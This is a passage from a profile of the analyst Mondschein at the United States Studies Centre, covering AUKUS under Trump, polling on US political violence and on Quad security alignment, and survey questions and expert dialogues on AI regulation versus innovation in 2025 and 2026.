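In 2025 the new Trump administration launched a review of AUKUS. According to *Next generation perspectives on the Australia US Alliance*, the review added to doubts about US commitment to its allies. Trump backed the submarine deal that October when he met the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The agreement was still in place when the centre ran its May 2026 poll, but only 31 per cent of Australians were confident their country would get the Virginia-class boats.

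Mondschein has so far been right that a Trump victory would not end AUKUS. It is harder to tell whether the agreement is secure, because Australia does not expect its first American submarine until the early 2030s, under a different president.

### Commentary on Trump's second term

Mondschein's other commentary in this period is mostly about American politics under Trump. On 12 September 2025 Open Forum listed an article by Mondschein on the killing of Charlie Kirk. According to the summary, which the site's editors may have written, the murder could tip the United States closer to anarchy or even civil war. The centre's survey from the previous month gives some support to the concern about political violence, but not to the prediction. It found that 56 per cent of Americans and 48 per cent of Australians were very concerned about political violence in the United States, up 5 and 11 points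 in a little over a year.

That October, while Trump was in Asia for two summits, Kalinauskas and Mondschein published an article on public opinion in the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. In the United States Studies Centre's *The four Quad publics are increasingly aligned on security*, they argued that people in all four countries saw the need for stronger partnerships despite their anxiety about Trump. More than half of Australians, Japanese and Indians thought his second term had been bad for their countries. Yet 41 to 49 per cent of people in each Quad country supported turning the group into a formal military alliance, and no more than 15 per cent opposed it.

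The article is right about the direction of opinion, but support is soft. None of the four countries had a majority in favour of a Quad alliance, and between 37 and 50 per cent of people had no firm view. A government that proposed a treaty would have to persuade many of them, and would probably have to tell them what burdens it might bring.

Mondschein also comments publicly on US politics as part of his job. He has co-hosted the United States Studies Centre's *USSC Briefing Room*, a podcast on American news and foreign policy, and in December 2025 he joined a panel on Trump's first year back in office. In 2026 he contributed to a collection by Green and colleagues. Most of its eleven authors teach or research American politics and society.

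### Artificial intelligence

Mondschein is not known to have made any statement of his own on AI, military AI or sharing technology under AUKUS. The closest he has come is a question in the 2024 and 2025 polls, which asked people to choose between regulating AI so that they could trust it and leading the world in AI innovation. In 2025, 67 per cent of Australians and 60 per cent of Americans chose regulation. Japanese respondents split evenly, at 32 per cent each, and Indians almost evenly, with 44 per cent for regulation and 45 per cent for rapid innovation. Results in all four countries were similar in 2026, though American support for regulation rose to 65 per cent.

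The question measures which goal people would put first, but not what rules they want or whether they think the two goals conflict. On 7 May 2025 the United States Studies Centre brought 60 experts to Sydney for a "Track 1.5" dialogue on AI, an informal meeting of officials and outsiders. Some of them doubted that the goals conflict. According to the centre's record of the day, the choice between regulation and innovation "can be a false one", because safeguards can build the trust that helps people adopt the technology.

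Microsoft and the Australian industry department supported the meeting. Participants discussed whether Australia could become a regional AI hub with close links to American technology. They also suggested areas for international cooperation, including the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI, independent risk assessments and the use of AI by cybercriminals. The record does not name Mondschein. He may have attended, but the meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what.

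In May 2026 the United States Studies Centre held another AI dialogue, in Canberra, with the Australian foreign affairs and industry departments. Two of its own AI specialists were the guests on the centre's *What next for the AI race?* (2026), a June episode of the podcast that Mondschein has co-hosted. Olivia Shen, the centre's Director of Strategic Technologies, and Johanna Lim, a research associate on Shen's team, took questions on whether governments can still shape AI, how data centres will affect Australia's energy grid, and what part Australia could play in the region.
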